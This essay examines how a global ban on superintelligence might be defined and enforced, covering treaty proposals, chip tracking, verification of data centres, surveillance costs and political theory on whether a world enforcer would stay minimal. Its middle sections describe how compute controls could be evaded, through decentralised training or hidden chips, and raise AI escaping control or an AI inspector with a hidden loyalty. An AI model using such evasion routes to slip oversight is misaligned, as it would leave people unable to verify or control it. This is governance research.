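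The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a broader rule called the general purpose criterion. It treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can store tonnes of chlorine for treating water, but chlorine in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon.

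The Convention also lists particular chemicals in schedules, which guide declarations and inspections but do not limit the ban. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not in the schedules, but the Convention already banned it as a chemical weapon. Member states agreed to add Novichoks to the schedules the following year.

A similar rule for AI might allow training only for permitted purposes, and only if the type and amount of training fit the purpose. The condition on amount would be useful because, according to Aguirre, AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. If a company said it was building a protein model and asked to train on most of the internet with 10²⁵ FLOP, an inspector would have good reason to refuse.

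The condition about purpose is much less useful for general-purpose AI. Unlike chlorine, which does not turn into a weapon by itself, a general-purpose AI can develop abilities that its makers never intended. A company can also honestly say that its purpose is to build a helpful assistant, and that purpose is compatible with almost any amount of training. People trying to build superintelligence often say that they want to cure diseases, so a ban that exempts peaceful purposes may exempt all of them. The condition therefore carries over well to the misuse of AI, such as designing a pathogen, but badly to the danger that an AI escapes its makers' control.

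The draft treaty deals with this by making intent easier to prove. It forbids states to develop superintelligence by any means, or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. It presumes that any unauthorised AI development over the limits aims at superintelligence, so a developer who breaks the FLOP limit cannot use good intentions as a defence. Like the Convention's schedules, the numerical limits give inspectors something definite to check, while the general ban covers what the limits miss. This seems the best available definition, but both parts need someone to keep interpreting and updating them.

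### Who may change the definition

Under the draft treaty, a technical body and its Director-General would do most of the updating of the definitions. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, appoints the Director-General, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Every Council member must agree to amend the treaty itself. Other countries can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council does not have to adopt their suggestions.

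A slower procedure would protect people better from an overzealous enforcer, but it would not keep up with AI progress. States have never formally amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, an AI treaty's FLOP limit would be 1,000 times too high after three years without an update.

A more general standard would need fewer updates. Scher and colleagues quote a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. No advance in algorithms would make that wording obsolete. But someone has to decide which scientists count, how many must agree, and whether the public has been persuaded, and whoever decides could keep the ban forever or end it the next day.

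The choice is therefore between precise rules that go out of date and lasting standards that give someone discretion. Precise rules eventually require discretion too, because someone has to revise them, but they make it more visible. Everyone can see when a threshold moves from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, while few people may notice an official gradually taking a broader view of what "materially advances" superintelligence.

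Under the draft treaty, if China wants to lower a threshold and the United States refuses, the threshold stays where it is and becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The founders could instead have the limit fall by a fixed factor every year unless the Council votes to stop it. A deadlock would then make the ban stricter, and if it lasted long enough, the enforcer would gain authority over home computers without anyone having voted for that.

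## The surveillance and force that a few prohibitions require

Enforcing even a one-sentence prohibition can require watching everybody. The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many people could break the rule, how visible their preparations are, how long those preparations take, and whether a single breach would be catastrophic.

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens differ on all four points. Few states have nuclear weapons, and the materials for them are hard to produce. One hidden bomb could destroy a city but not civilisation, so regular inspections of a limited number of sites might be enough. Now suppose any biology student could, in a weekend at home, make a pathogen that kills billions. The rule against it would be just as short, but huge numbers of people could break it, their preparations would look like a hobby, and a monthly inspection would nearly always come too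 late. As Bostrom notes, even visible preparations help only if the enforcer can distinguish them from activities it does not want to forbid.

Because a single breach could be fatal, enforcement must be far more reliable than ordinary policing. Society survives the many crimes that police fail to prevent. If 8,000 people were trying to release such a pathogen, an enforcer that stopped 99.9% of them would still let eight succeed. To keep the chance of even one success below 10%, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 76,000.

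### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes an imaginary system, the High-tech Panopticon, that might come close to this standard. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time, including hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the video goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can see them. Encrypting messages would not hide them, because the authorities could watch people type. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of all the other ways such a system could be used.

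The system has some safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and AI and people check what the officers do. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of the citizens think it needs investigating.

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. That is still correct. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* projects world GDP of $123.6 trillion, based on IMF data. Covering 8 billion people would cost $1.12 trillion, or about 0.9% of that, and covering 8.5 billion would take 0.96%.

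However, the $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of what the system would cost today. It comes to 38 cents a day, which would have to cover the tag, data transmission, AI and officers. It would also be a heavy burden in poor countries, at 14% of income for someone who earns $1,000 a year. But cost probably won't prevent anyone from building the system for long, because cameras, storage and AI keep getting cheaper. Bostrom thinks it might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

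### False alarms

Accuracy is a harder problem. Suppose that one person in a million is a plotter, and that a detector catches every plotter but also wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. In a population of 8 billion, it would flag 8,000 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be a plotter.

If the detector made new mistakes every day, it would raise 8 million false alarms daily. Checking each for half an hour would occupy 500,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. The world could afford that many officers, so the greater harm would be to the people flagged. Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support jailing 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. Jailing everyone this detector flagged would put 1,000 innocent people in jail for every genuine plotter.

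A second check would help the innocent, but it might also let some plotters go. If officers cleared 99% of the innocent people and 1% of the plotters, 80,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion and 80 plotters would go free. When one plotter can kill billions, the enforcer has a strong reason to keep suspecting innocent people.

Bostrom mentions milder options, such as tagging only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", or denying suspects access to dangerous equipment. A list works only if the enforcer already knows roughly who the plotters are. Denying access is more promising, provided the equipment is scarce.

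### Enforcement at a bottleneck

If everyone who wants to break a rule needs the same scarce resource, the enforcer can monitor that resource instead of people. For AI, the resource could be computing hardware, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). If an enforcer had to check 5,000 data centres with a detector that also made mistakes 0.1% of the time, there would be five false alarms instead of 8 million. Each would mean an unwelcome visit to a company rather than to someone's home.

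MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses this bottleneck to enforce its limits on training. Intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing AI chips, using supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors could also demand access to suspicious sites ("challenge inspections"). Officials would track new chips from the factory to prevent smuggling. Monitors would then check whether the chips were running existing AIs or training new ones. Because the United States and China do not trust each other, the treaty supports each country checking independently.

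*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately if inspectors had access. The alternative, having chips report their own location, would require special mechanisms on the chips.

The draft treaty also restricts research. Hardware inspections can't detect ideas, so the treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find restricted research. This means the enforcer has to watch people again, although only researchers.

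A broader prohibition can sometimes need less surveillance. If nobody may own advanced AI chips, an inspector who finds one has found a breach, but if some uses are legal, the inspector also has to know what each chip is doing. For much the same reason, Baruch wanted his Authority to run every dangerous atomic plant. Founders may therefore have to accept either broader prohibitions or more surveillance.

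### The deal in Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal to permit AI development while watching it closely is *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and leaves time to work on making it safe.

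In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Alexander explains how the two countries would check on each other. Only a few companies design AI chips, and the few factories that can make them are in countries that the two powers control or strongly influence. The governments would order these factories to supply only licensed customers, and would trace older chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project expects the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. After a pause, companies could train new models up to a capability limit, which the two countries would raise together.

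Plan A also requires "total research transparency". The blogger hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models, but would not release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then notice dangerous research, which should make the enforcer less dependent on its own inspectors. But they could also copy the research, so a country that broke the deal could immediately use every banned technique.

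The remaining 1.5% of chips could support a secret project. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI improves itself explosively, and the AI Futures Project gives it less than a 10% chance of success. One reader objected that China would still gain by cheating, because the deal would slow down the United States even if the secret project failed. The objection is reasonable because a low chance of success doesn't deter cheating if failure has few consequences. Deterrence would therefore require a serious penalty for cheating.

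### When bottlenecks fail

Cheaper training is the most predictable way for a bottleneck to fail. Alexander accepts that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no deal of this kind will work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a few decades.

Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a Google DeepMind method for such training that uses network bandwidth 100 times more efficiently. He points out that much AI policy assumes governments can simply watch large data centres. Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, replies that the largest decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale and still used specialised AI chips.

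That is reassuring for now, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, a run of that size will match today's frontier models in three years. At the threefold rate in MIRI's draft treaty, matching them would take a little over six years.

Ordinary devices are a more distant concern. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could use in secret. If production were on course to roughly double, Plan A suggests capping it or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Either measure would affect what people can buy without requiring the enforcer to monitor what they do at home.

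Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, because anyone can copy the file. Plan A would ban new open-weight models but would not search for old ones. It supports the ban mainly because people can easily remove the safeguards from such models and because a secret project could use them to catch up. In 2026, Alexander expected that within six to 12 months open models would match Mythos, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public as too dangerous.

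If a released model turned out to help people make plagues, the enforcer could search every computer for copies, or it could control something else that making a plague requires, such as DNA synthesis. Controlling DNA synthesis would be far less intrusive, but not every danger allows such an alternative. For example, someone hacking with an AI's help needs only a computer and an internet connection.

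### Inspections that reveal less

Inspectors who examine a rival's data centre could steal its secrets, or spy on its customers if they can read the data passing through it. Engineers are working on checks that would reveal only whether the operator has obeyed the rules.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to check what an operator's AI chips are doing. The operator records the chips' work but gives the inspector only hashes, which are short codes computed from each record. If the operator later changes a record, it will no longer match its hash. The inspector picks records at random, and the operator puts them into a sealed computing facility, which repeats the work and discloses a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. If 1% of the records conceal forbidden work that this check would expose, testing 300 randomly chosen records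 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one violation.

The operator must not be able to leave anything out of the records, so the design also needs taps on the network cables. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and taps inside it about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million for the outside taps and $20–150 million for the inside ones. Inspectors would probably have to take random samples of the inside traffic because there is so much of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a device to stop operators from smuggling out results by subtler means, such as tiny variations in timing, but nobody had built a demonstration version when the design was published in April.

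The parts of a verification system are plausible, but the whole system is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and Alexander more recently put it at one to two years. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the United States build test beds and a first fully verifiable data centre. Zero-knowledge proofs would be better, because they let an operator prove mathematically that it followed a rule without revealing the data, but they are not yet practical for this purpose.

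Another option is to record everything but keep the recordings sealed. Under what Bostrom calls structured transparency, several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they legitimately needed. Cryptographers already know how to split a key among several holders. But the recordings would still exist, and a government that controlled all the key-holders could open them. Bostrom calls a surveillance system that is ready but unused "turnkey totalitarianism", and admits that building one carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

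An AI inspector could examine everything, report only breaches and delete the rest. This would suit a minimal enforcer well, because no human official would see innocent people's lives. But it seems the least mature of these options. Both sides would have to trust that nobody had given the AI a hidden loyalty, and it would still raise false alarms. It would also be easy to abuse, since whoever controls the AI could change what it reports without installing new cameras.

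None of these methods finds hidden data centres. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that, even with these methods, someone has to judge whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or a secret project.

### Is chip regulation a surveillance state?

Alexander compares Plan A's controls to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, though many critics think the controls would amount to mass surveillance. Under the medicine rules, factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. An advanced AI chip costs about $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Alexander points out that the Trump administration imposed identity checks on chip buyers in January 2026 with hardly any public protest. He accepts that banning new open-weight models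 is a real loss of freedom.

The comparison works well for the rules on making, selling and storing chips, but is less convincing for what the chips process. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, at a time when businesses and political campaigns depend on it. The plan promises that some services will keep no record of users' conversations. But according to the essay, the full guarantee covers the equivalent of only 100,000 H100 chips, while up to 100 billion could run without any such protection.

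One of Plan A's creators replied that most alternatives would be worse for privacy because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI under them. The creator added that the plan would still work with far more private computing and without the ban on open weights. If so, the planners should adopt both changes. The critic's deeper worry is that governments could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules, since the deal sets no penalty for doing so.

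Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and against searches, and calls it a "recipe for authoritarianism". Mowshowitz considers this hyperbolic and says the real disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming. That is true of many critics, and Naam does doubt that AI could improve itself explosively, but someone who expects superintelligence soon can still worry about who controls the inspectors. *Draconian measures can increase the risk* argues more moderately that some controls on chip sales are justified but severe ones carry catastrophic risks of their own.

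Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is unsure which side is right about AI progress. Mowshowitz quotes his suggestion that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Waiting for these signs would avoid imposing the controls too early, but they might come too late to build an inspection system, as Bostrom fears.

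### Stopping a great power

Inspectors can do very little if a great power refuses to let them in. The draft treaty provides for export controls, sanctions and visa bans in response, and for disrupting the forbidden project if necessary. Sanctions might persuade a small country that has to import its chips to comply, but a great power that makes its own could endure them until it had finished the project.

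The enforcer would then have to disable the data centres by sabotage or attack them through the country's air defences. If the country had nuclear weapons, the enforcer would also need to disarm it, survive its retaliation, or convince it that retaliating would be pointless. With those abilities, the enforcer could also force the country to change its laws, borders or government, even if the enforcer's mandate mentioned only AI.

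Plan A tries to avoid the need for such overwhelming force by making both powers vulnerable in advance. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other side. If either side broke the deal, both could expect to lose their computers, which the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

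In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an explosion in AI capabilities about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (365/5²) and 14 hours in 2040 (365/5⁴). The other side would have to detect the breach and destroy the data centres within that time, while the defector did everything it could to protect them.

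The enforcing state would also have to be willing to use force. In a nuclear stand-off, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Similarly, China might hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would lose its own in return. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which make up most of the physical wealth in Plan A's economy. A president unsure whether the danger was real might delay for days, and by then an attack could be too late.

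Evidence of a breach would probably be disputed too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether a piece of AI research is dangerous. Plan A has no formal procedure for settling such disputes, and in the scenario the two presidents bargain and shout at each other until one gives way. The same Plan A author answered that even this would be better than the present race, and invited critics to suggest something better. This is a fair defence of Plan A as better than no deal. But settling disputes this way leaves Plan A without a fixed mandate, because the deal forbids whatever the powers with the most bargaining strength want it to.

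Davidson suggests overcoming hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. A defector could then no longer hope that its rival would hesitate to strike. But the people who had agreed to the treaty would live under an AI enforcer that could destroy most of the economy, and a false alarm could trigger an attack.

Even without automation, the same switch could serve other purposes. Withholding the "continue" messages would stop a bank or an army as easily as a forbidden training run. The critique *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China triggers the destruction because its economy depends less on AI chips and would suffer less. Buterin distinguishes a button that shuts down everyone's computers from one whose owner can exempt itself. Under Plan A, a country that cuts off its rival can expect to lose its own computers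 in return. A single enforcer would have no rival to retaliate, so it could cut off one country, company or political party without losing its own computers.

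## Whether a night-watchman state stays minimal

An enforcer that can switch off a whole country's computers could do far more than its short mandate requires. Political philosophers have long debated a smaller version of this problem, a national state that holds a monopoly of force but uses it only to protect people. The best-known defence of such a state is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book mainly argues that a minimal state can be justified. It says much less about whether one would stay minimal, which is a separate question.

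### Nozick's derivation

Nozick starts with people who have rights but no government. Each of them may punish anyone who violates those rights. But people are generous judges in their own cases, so they punish too harshly and start feuds. A minimal state then develops in four steps, although nobody intends to create one:

1. People form groups to protect one another. Nobody wants to be on call all day or to fight for a paranoid neighbour, so they hire professional agencies that investigate complaints.
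2. One agency, or a federation of agencies, comes to dominate each area. If one agency keeps winning fights, its rivals' customers switch to it. If each wins near its own headquarters, they divide the territory. If they are evenly matched, they set up a common court of appeal to avoid constant battles.
3. The dominant agency stops outsiders from punishing its customers by methods it considers unreliable or unfair. Nobody is strong enough to overrule it, so it has a monopoly of force in practice. This is an "ultraminimal state", which protects only those who pay.
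4. The agency compensates the outsiders who can no longer enforce their own rights. The cheapest way is to protect them against its customers, at a reduced price if necessary. Almost everyone now has protection, and the agency has become a minimal state.

Protection tends towards monopoly because its value, unlike a coat's, depends on how strong other people's protectors are. The second-best protection agency is not much use against the customers of the best one.

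The fourth step relies on Nozick's principle of compensation. Forbidding someone with epilepsy to drive makes other people safer, but it seriously disadvantages a person who might never have had an accident. Those who gain must make up for that disadvantage. If taxis would cost the person $5,000 a year and running a car would have cost $3,000, they owe the person $2,000 a year. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on others. Similarly, a country that had to give up peaceful AI research for everyone's safety might be owed compensation by the countries that became safer.

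### Weak steps in the derivation

The second step may not produce a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that agencies with a common court could keep competing over prices and services. This objection matters less for singletons, which Bostrom defines to include stable alliances whose members reliably act together.

Compensation is a more serious weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's derivation works only if the dominant agency may override outsiders' rights as long as it compensates them. Yet Nozick also insists that nobody may use people for other ends without their consent. If compensation is enough, a state could tax people against their will and compensate them with protection, and it is hard to see why it could not do the same with roads or hospitals. Nozick's reply to the anarchist therefore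 also weakens the case against larger governments.

In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, published in Mises Daily, the economist Murray Rothbard objected that no existing state arose in this way, so the derivation cannot justify any of them. A possible reply is that a state's present conduct matters more than its origins. If plunderers seized power but later only protected people's rights, their violent beginnings would seem a poor reason to reject what they do now. For the same reason, a peaceful founding would not excuse an enforcer that later became abusive.

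The biggest difficulty for a minimal singleton is a limit that Nozick himself sets. The dominant agency may not stop people from joining a competitor, or stop a competitor from growing stronger, just to keep its own position. People may forbid acts that are wrong, or that are dangerous even if nobody makes a further wrong decision, but not acts that only make a later wrong decision more likely. For example, a country may attack first if a neighbour is about to use a device against it that has a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of war. It may not attack a neighbour that is only building up its army, even if the chance of eventual war is also 2.5%.

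This principle would allow a ban on training an AI that might escape control, or on making a pathogen that might leak, because the disaster could happen without anyone deciding to cause it. It would not allow a ban on a missile shield, or on an alliance that might one day resist the enforcer. A singleton needs bans of this second kind to remain supreme, so Nozick's argument supports an enforcer that happens to be dominant but not one that makes its dominance permanent. He accepts that potential victims may have to wait, even if they will then be less able to defend themselves. That is much easier to accept when the danger is a rival security firm than when it is the end of civilisation.

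### Respecting rights and minimising violations

Nozick's theory also depends on how an enforcer treats the rules it protects. Nozick imagines a mob killing people and burning houses over a crime. Punishing an innocent man for that crime would calm the mob and prevent many worse violations. Someone trying to minimise the total violation of rights, a view Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights", would punish him. But if rights are side constraints, they limit what an agent may itself do, so the agent would refuse to punish him even to stop others from doing worse.

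A world enforcer could face the same choice. Suppose its only rule is that nobody may use nuclear weapons, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that a rebel general will fire ten nuclear missiles tomorrow. The only sure way to destroy them is with a nuclear missile of its own. If it waits, it can expect six breaches (0.6 × 10), and if it fires, there will be one. An enforcer that minimises breaches would fire, while one that treats the rule as a side constraint could try sabotage or conventional bombs but not a nuclear weapon.

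An enforcer that cared only about minimising the number of breaches would also have a reason to expand. It would want to control newspapers, schools or elections if doing so made breaches even slightly less likely. A short list of prohibitions does not prevent this, because the prohibitions apply to others and don't limit the enforcer's own methods.

An enforcer needs both a task and a separate set of limits. Side constraints alone are not enough, because a government that only obeys the rule "do not use nuclear weapons" has no duty to stop anyone else from using them. Nozick describes a structure that would fit, in which the agent considers only acts that violate no constraint and chooses the one that best achieves the goal. The limits would have to cover the enforcer's methods, including spying, deception and interference in politics. Building such limits into an AI is a further problem.

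Nozick leaves open whether constraints may be violated to avert "catastrophic moral horror". An ordinary police force rarely has to consider this exception, but a minimal singleton exists to prevent catastrophes, so it could invoke the exception in nearly every important case. Nozick also does not settle when defenders may harm innocent people who are in the way. For a singleton, these could include the night staff of an illegal data centre.

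Some critics think the constraints were too rigid from the start. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". People's separateness might well justify strong constraints but not absolute ones. Founders who agreed would have to state in advance how great a danger must be before a constraint can be overridden, and let someone other than the enforcer decide whether a danger is that great.

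### Why a monopolist of force might expand

Nozick admits that the last step of his argument depends on the people who run an ultraminimal state fulfilling their duty to compensate outsiders, and that they "might choose not to do so". He also expects a dominant agency to tend strongly to consider everyone else's procedures unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such an agency would have no competitors to keep its prices down and its quality up, and that Nozick mentions no constitutional limits in place of competition.

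He does give one reason for stability, which is that a minimal state has no power to enrich some people at the expense of others, so it is an unattractive target for those who want to get rich through politics. In *The Capitalist State*, the economist Anthony de Jasay (1998) thinks that a state would stay minimal only if its rulers found their satisfactions outside governing, perhaps in watching rare butterflies. Their one good reason to hold office would be to keep zealots out and leave them few powers to use if they ever got in. The French revolutionaries, by contrast, inherited a strong central administration from the monarchy and used it for the Terror.

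A minimal singleton would be an extremely attractive target for capture. Its mandate would be small, but it would have more power than anyone else in the world, and whoever captured it could use that power for other purposes.

Jasay argues in *The State* that a state that monopolises law enforcement can always free itself from its constitution. He therefore rejects the common comparison of a constitution to the ropes that kept Ulysses from steering towards the sirens, since Ulysses could not untie himself. He prefers the comparison of a lady who wears a chastity belt and keeps the key by her bed. He thinks a constitutional court does not solve the problem, because a court inside the state will eventually come to think like the state, and the state can coerce or replace a court outside it. His examples are the American Supreme Court, which stopped obstructing Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal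 in 1937, and the French Constitutional Council, which he thinks could not have blocked the nationalisations of the early 1980s.

The French example is weaker than Jasay suggests. In January 1982 the Council accepted nationalisation in principle but rejected the terms of compensation, so the government had to offer shareholders more. The constitution made the policy more expensive but did not stop a determined majority. Jasay allows for this when he says constitutions can deter a state that is only "marginally motivated". He thinks stronger protection comes from the balance of forces between a state and its subjects. A singleton has by definition tipped that balance in its own favour. In Econlib's *A Conversation with Anthony de Jasay*, he says he does not believe a minimal state is achievable.

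The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe reaches a similar conclusion in *Democracy: The God That Failed* (2001). He argues that a state with the final say in every dispute, including those in which it is a party, can provoke a conflict and then rule in its own favour. Because it also sets the taxes people must pay for protection, it has an incentive to charge more and protect less. Hoppe identifies the direction of a monopolist's incentives, but not how strong they are compared with fear of revolt, elections or the loss of taxpayers to other countries.

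Governments can also grow without any bad intentions. Buchanan (1975), in *The Threat of Leviathan*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, compares this to overeating, where each meal seems worthwhile and the person still ends up fat. Suppose a public project costs $90 plus $10 to collect the taxes, and brings benefits of $103. Adding a second, identical project raises the cost of collection to $12 for each. The second project's benefits of $103 still exceed its own cost of $102, so a majority approves it. But the first project now costs $2 more as well. Together the projects cost $204 and bring benefits of $206, so the surplus has fallen from $3 to $2.

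The economist James Buchanan distinguished a protective state, which enforces basic rights, from a productive state, which supplies what Econlib calls "the other public goods that individuals may want". His example is about the productive state, which a minimal enforcer would lack, but the same thing can happen with powers instead of money. Access to one more database might clearly help an enforcer catch plotters, while making every power it already has slightly easier to abuse. If its overseers consider each request separately, they will tend to overlook the added risk of abuse.

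*The Protective State*, a Mercatus Center paper by Christopher Coyne, argues that protection itself can threaten liberty even when the state's activities are legitimate. It identifies five channels: the interpretation of open-ended rules, institutional changes that stay within the constraints on the state, the centralisation of power, the growth of skills that make coercion easier, and the growth of equipment that does the same. The paper calls this a "distressingly severe challenge" to Buchanan's hope of limiting government by constitution, because his scheme needs a protective state before it can have anything else. All five channels would apply to a world enforcer, which would have to interpret words such as "rival", train thousands of people in surveillance, and buy the equipment they need.

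### What has happened to public spending

The arguments that states expand can't be used to predict how fast they will. The economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht compiled the longest comparable record in *Public Spending in the 20th Century* (2000). On average, governments in the industrial countries spent about 11% of GDP around 1870 and about 45% in the mid-1990s. Some of the early figures cover only central government, so the true increase was somewhat smaller.

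| Period | Average at the end of the period | Change in percentage points | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 13% | +2 | Rising incomes, few large wars |
| 1913–1920 | 19% | +6 | First World War |
| 1920–1937 | 23% | +4 | Depression, wider franchise |
| 1937–1960 | 28% | +5 | Second World War, early Cold War |
| 1960–1980 | 43% | +15 | Fast growth, expanding welfare states |
| 1980–mid-1990s | 45% | +2 | Slower growth, some cutbacks |

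Since then the average has mostly stayed between 40% and 45%, apart from jumps after the financial crisis of 2008 and during the pandemic of 2020. Countries differ widely. In recent years France has spent about 57% of GDP, the United States less than 40%, and Switzerland about a third.

Governments have also cut back. Swedish government spending fell from more than 65% of GDP in 1993 to about half by 2019. Canada's fell from just over 50% in the early 1990s to about 40% before the 2008 crisis. Ireland's share fell even further, but profits booked there by multinational companies inflate its GDP. In all three countries, voters could change the government and lenders could demand higher interest, so both groups could make the state spend less without overthrowing it.

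No single explanation fits the whole record. In the 19th century the German economist Adolph Wagner predicted that public spending would grow faster than income, because richer and more complex societies want more from government. His prediction fits the years from 1960 to 1980, but not the period before 1913, when incomes per person rose by more than half and public spending's share of income barely moved, or the period since the mid-1990s, when incomes rose and the share stayed roughly flat.

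Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) that in a crisis such as a war, people accept taxes they would have refused in peacetime, and that the government afterwards keeps part of the money for other uses. Robert Higgs added in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the lasting change is often in powers and beliefs rather than spending. In 1933, for example, Roosevelt closed the American banks under a 1917 wartime law on trading with the enemy.

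The two periods that include the world wars account for 11 of the 34 percentage points of growth in the table. Even large wartime increases can mostly reverse. American federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to 43% in 1944, but fell below 12% by 1948. British public spending fell from more than a fifth of national income during the Napoleonic Wars to about a tenth by 1870. Crises therefore explain part of the growth, but something else has to keep spending high after they end.

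Voters may be one cause of the growth in government spending. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard (1981) argued that giving poorer people the vote increases redistribution, because the voter in the middle then earns less than the average income and gains from taxing the rich. This would help to explain why British spending eventually returned to about its pre-war share of national income after 1815, when few people could vote, but stayed well above it after 1918, despite sharp cuts. It also fits Tanzi and Schuknecht's finding that subsidies and transfers, such as pensions, rose from about 1% of GDP around 1870 to more than 20% by the mid-1990s. The timing fits less well, since the biggest increase came decades after most of these countries had adopted universal suffrage.

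Nozick concludes that democratic redistribution will mostly favour the middle class. He reasons that the poorest 51% of voters could take money from the richest 49%, but the richest 49% can always offer the 2% in the middle a little more to join them instead.

### What carries over to a world enforcer

Most of the recorded growth in government spending came from pensions, health care and other services that a minimal enforcer would not provide, so it is weak evidence that a minimal singleton would expand in the same way. Defence, the part of government most like an enforcer, did not grow steadily, and by the mid-1990s industrial countries spent only about 2% of GDP on it.

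An enforcer could gain enormous power while spending little, so a small budget would not show that it had stayed minimal. The worldwide surveillance system that Bostrom imagines would cost less than 1% of world GDP, a smaller share than many countries spend on pensions out of their own GDP. Better measures would be how many people the enforcer watches, how many kinds of conduct it forbids, and how often it uses force.

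Wagner's explanation might apply in a changed form. A richer world would have more laboratories and computers that someone could use to break the rules, so the enforcer would have more to watch, even if its mandate stayed the same and people wanted no more services from it.

Governments might ask a world enforcer to settle their disputes, even if voters asked it for nothing. Jasay argues that once a sovereign exists, people bring their disputes to it, because they have less reason to compromise when they can appeal to someone stronger. A country losing a quarrel over water or borders would have a strong incentive to claim that the dispute involved forbidden weapons. The enforcer could refuse to step in, but each refusal would favour whichever side was winning, so even a reluctant enforcer would be under pressure to become a court.

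Of the past causes of government growth, emergencies are probably the most likely to affect a minimal singleton too. A singleton that prevented wars between states would remove the emergencies that most often enlarged governments in the past. It would still face attempted breaches, false alarms and new technologies, and after a near miss few people would object to more surveillance. Since a single failure could be fatal, the enforcer could also argue that the danger never passes. American voters could see after 1945 that the war was over, but people living under a secretive enforcer might have to take its word about how many plots it had stopped.

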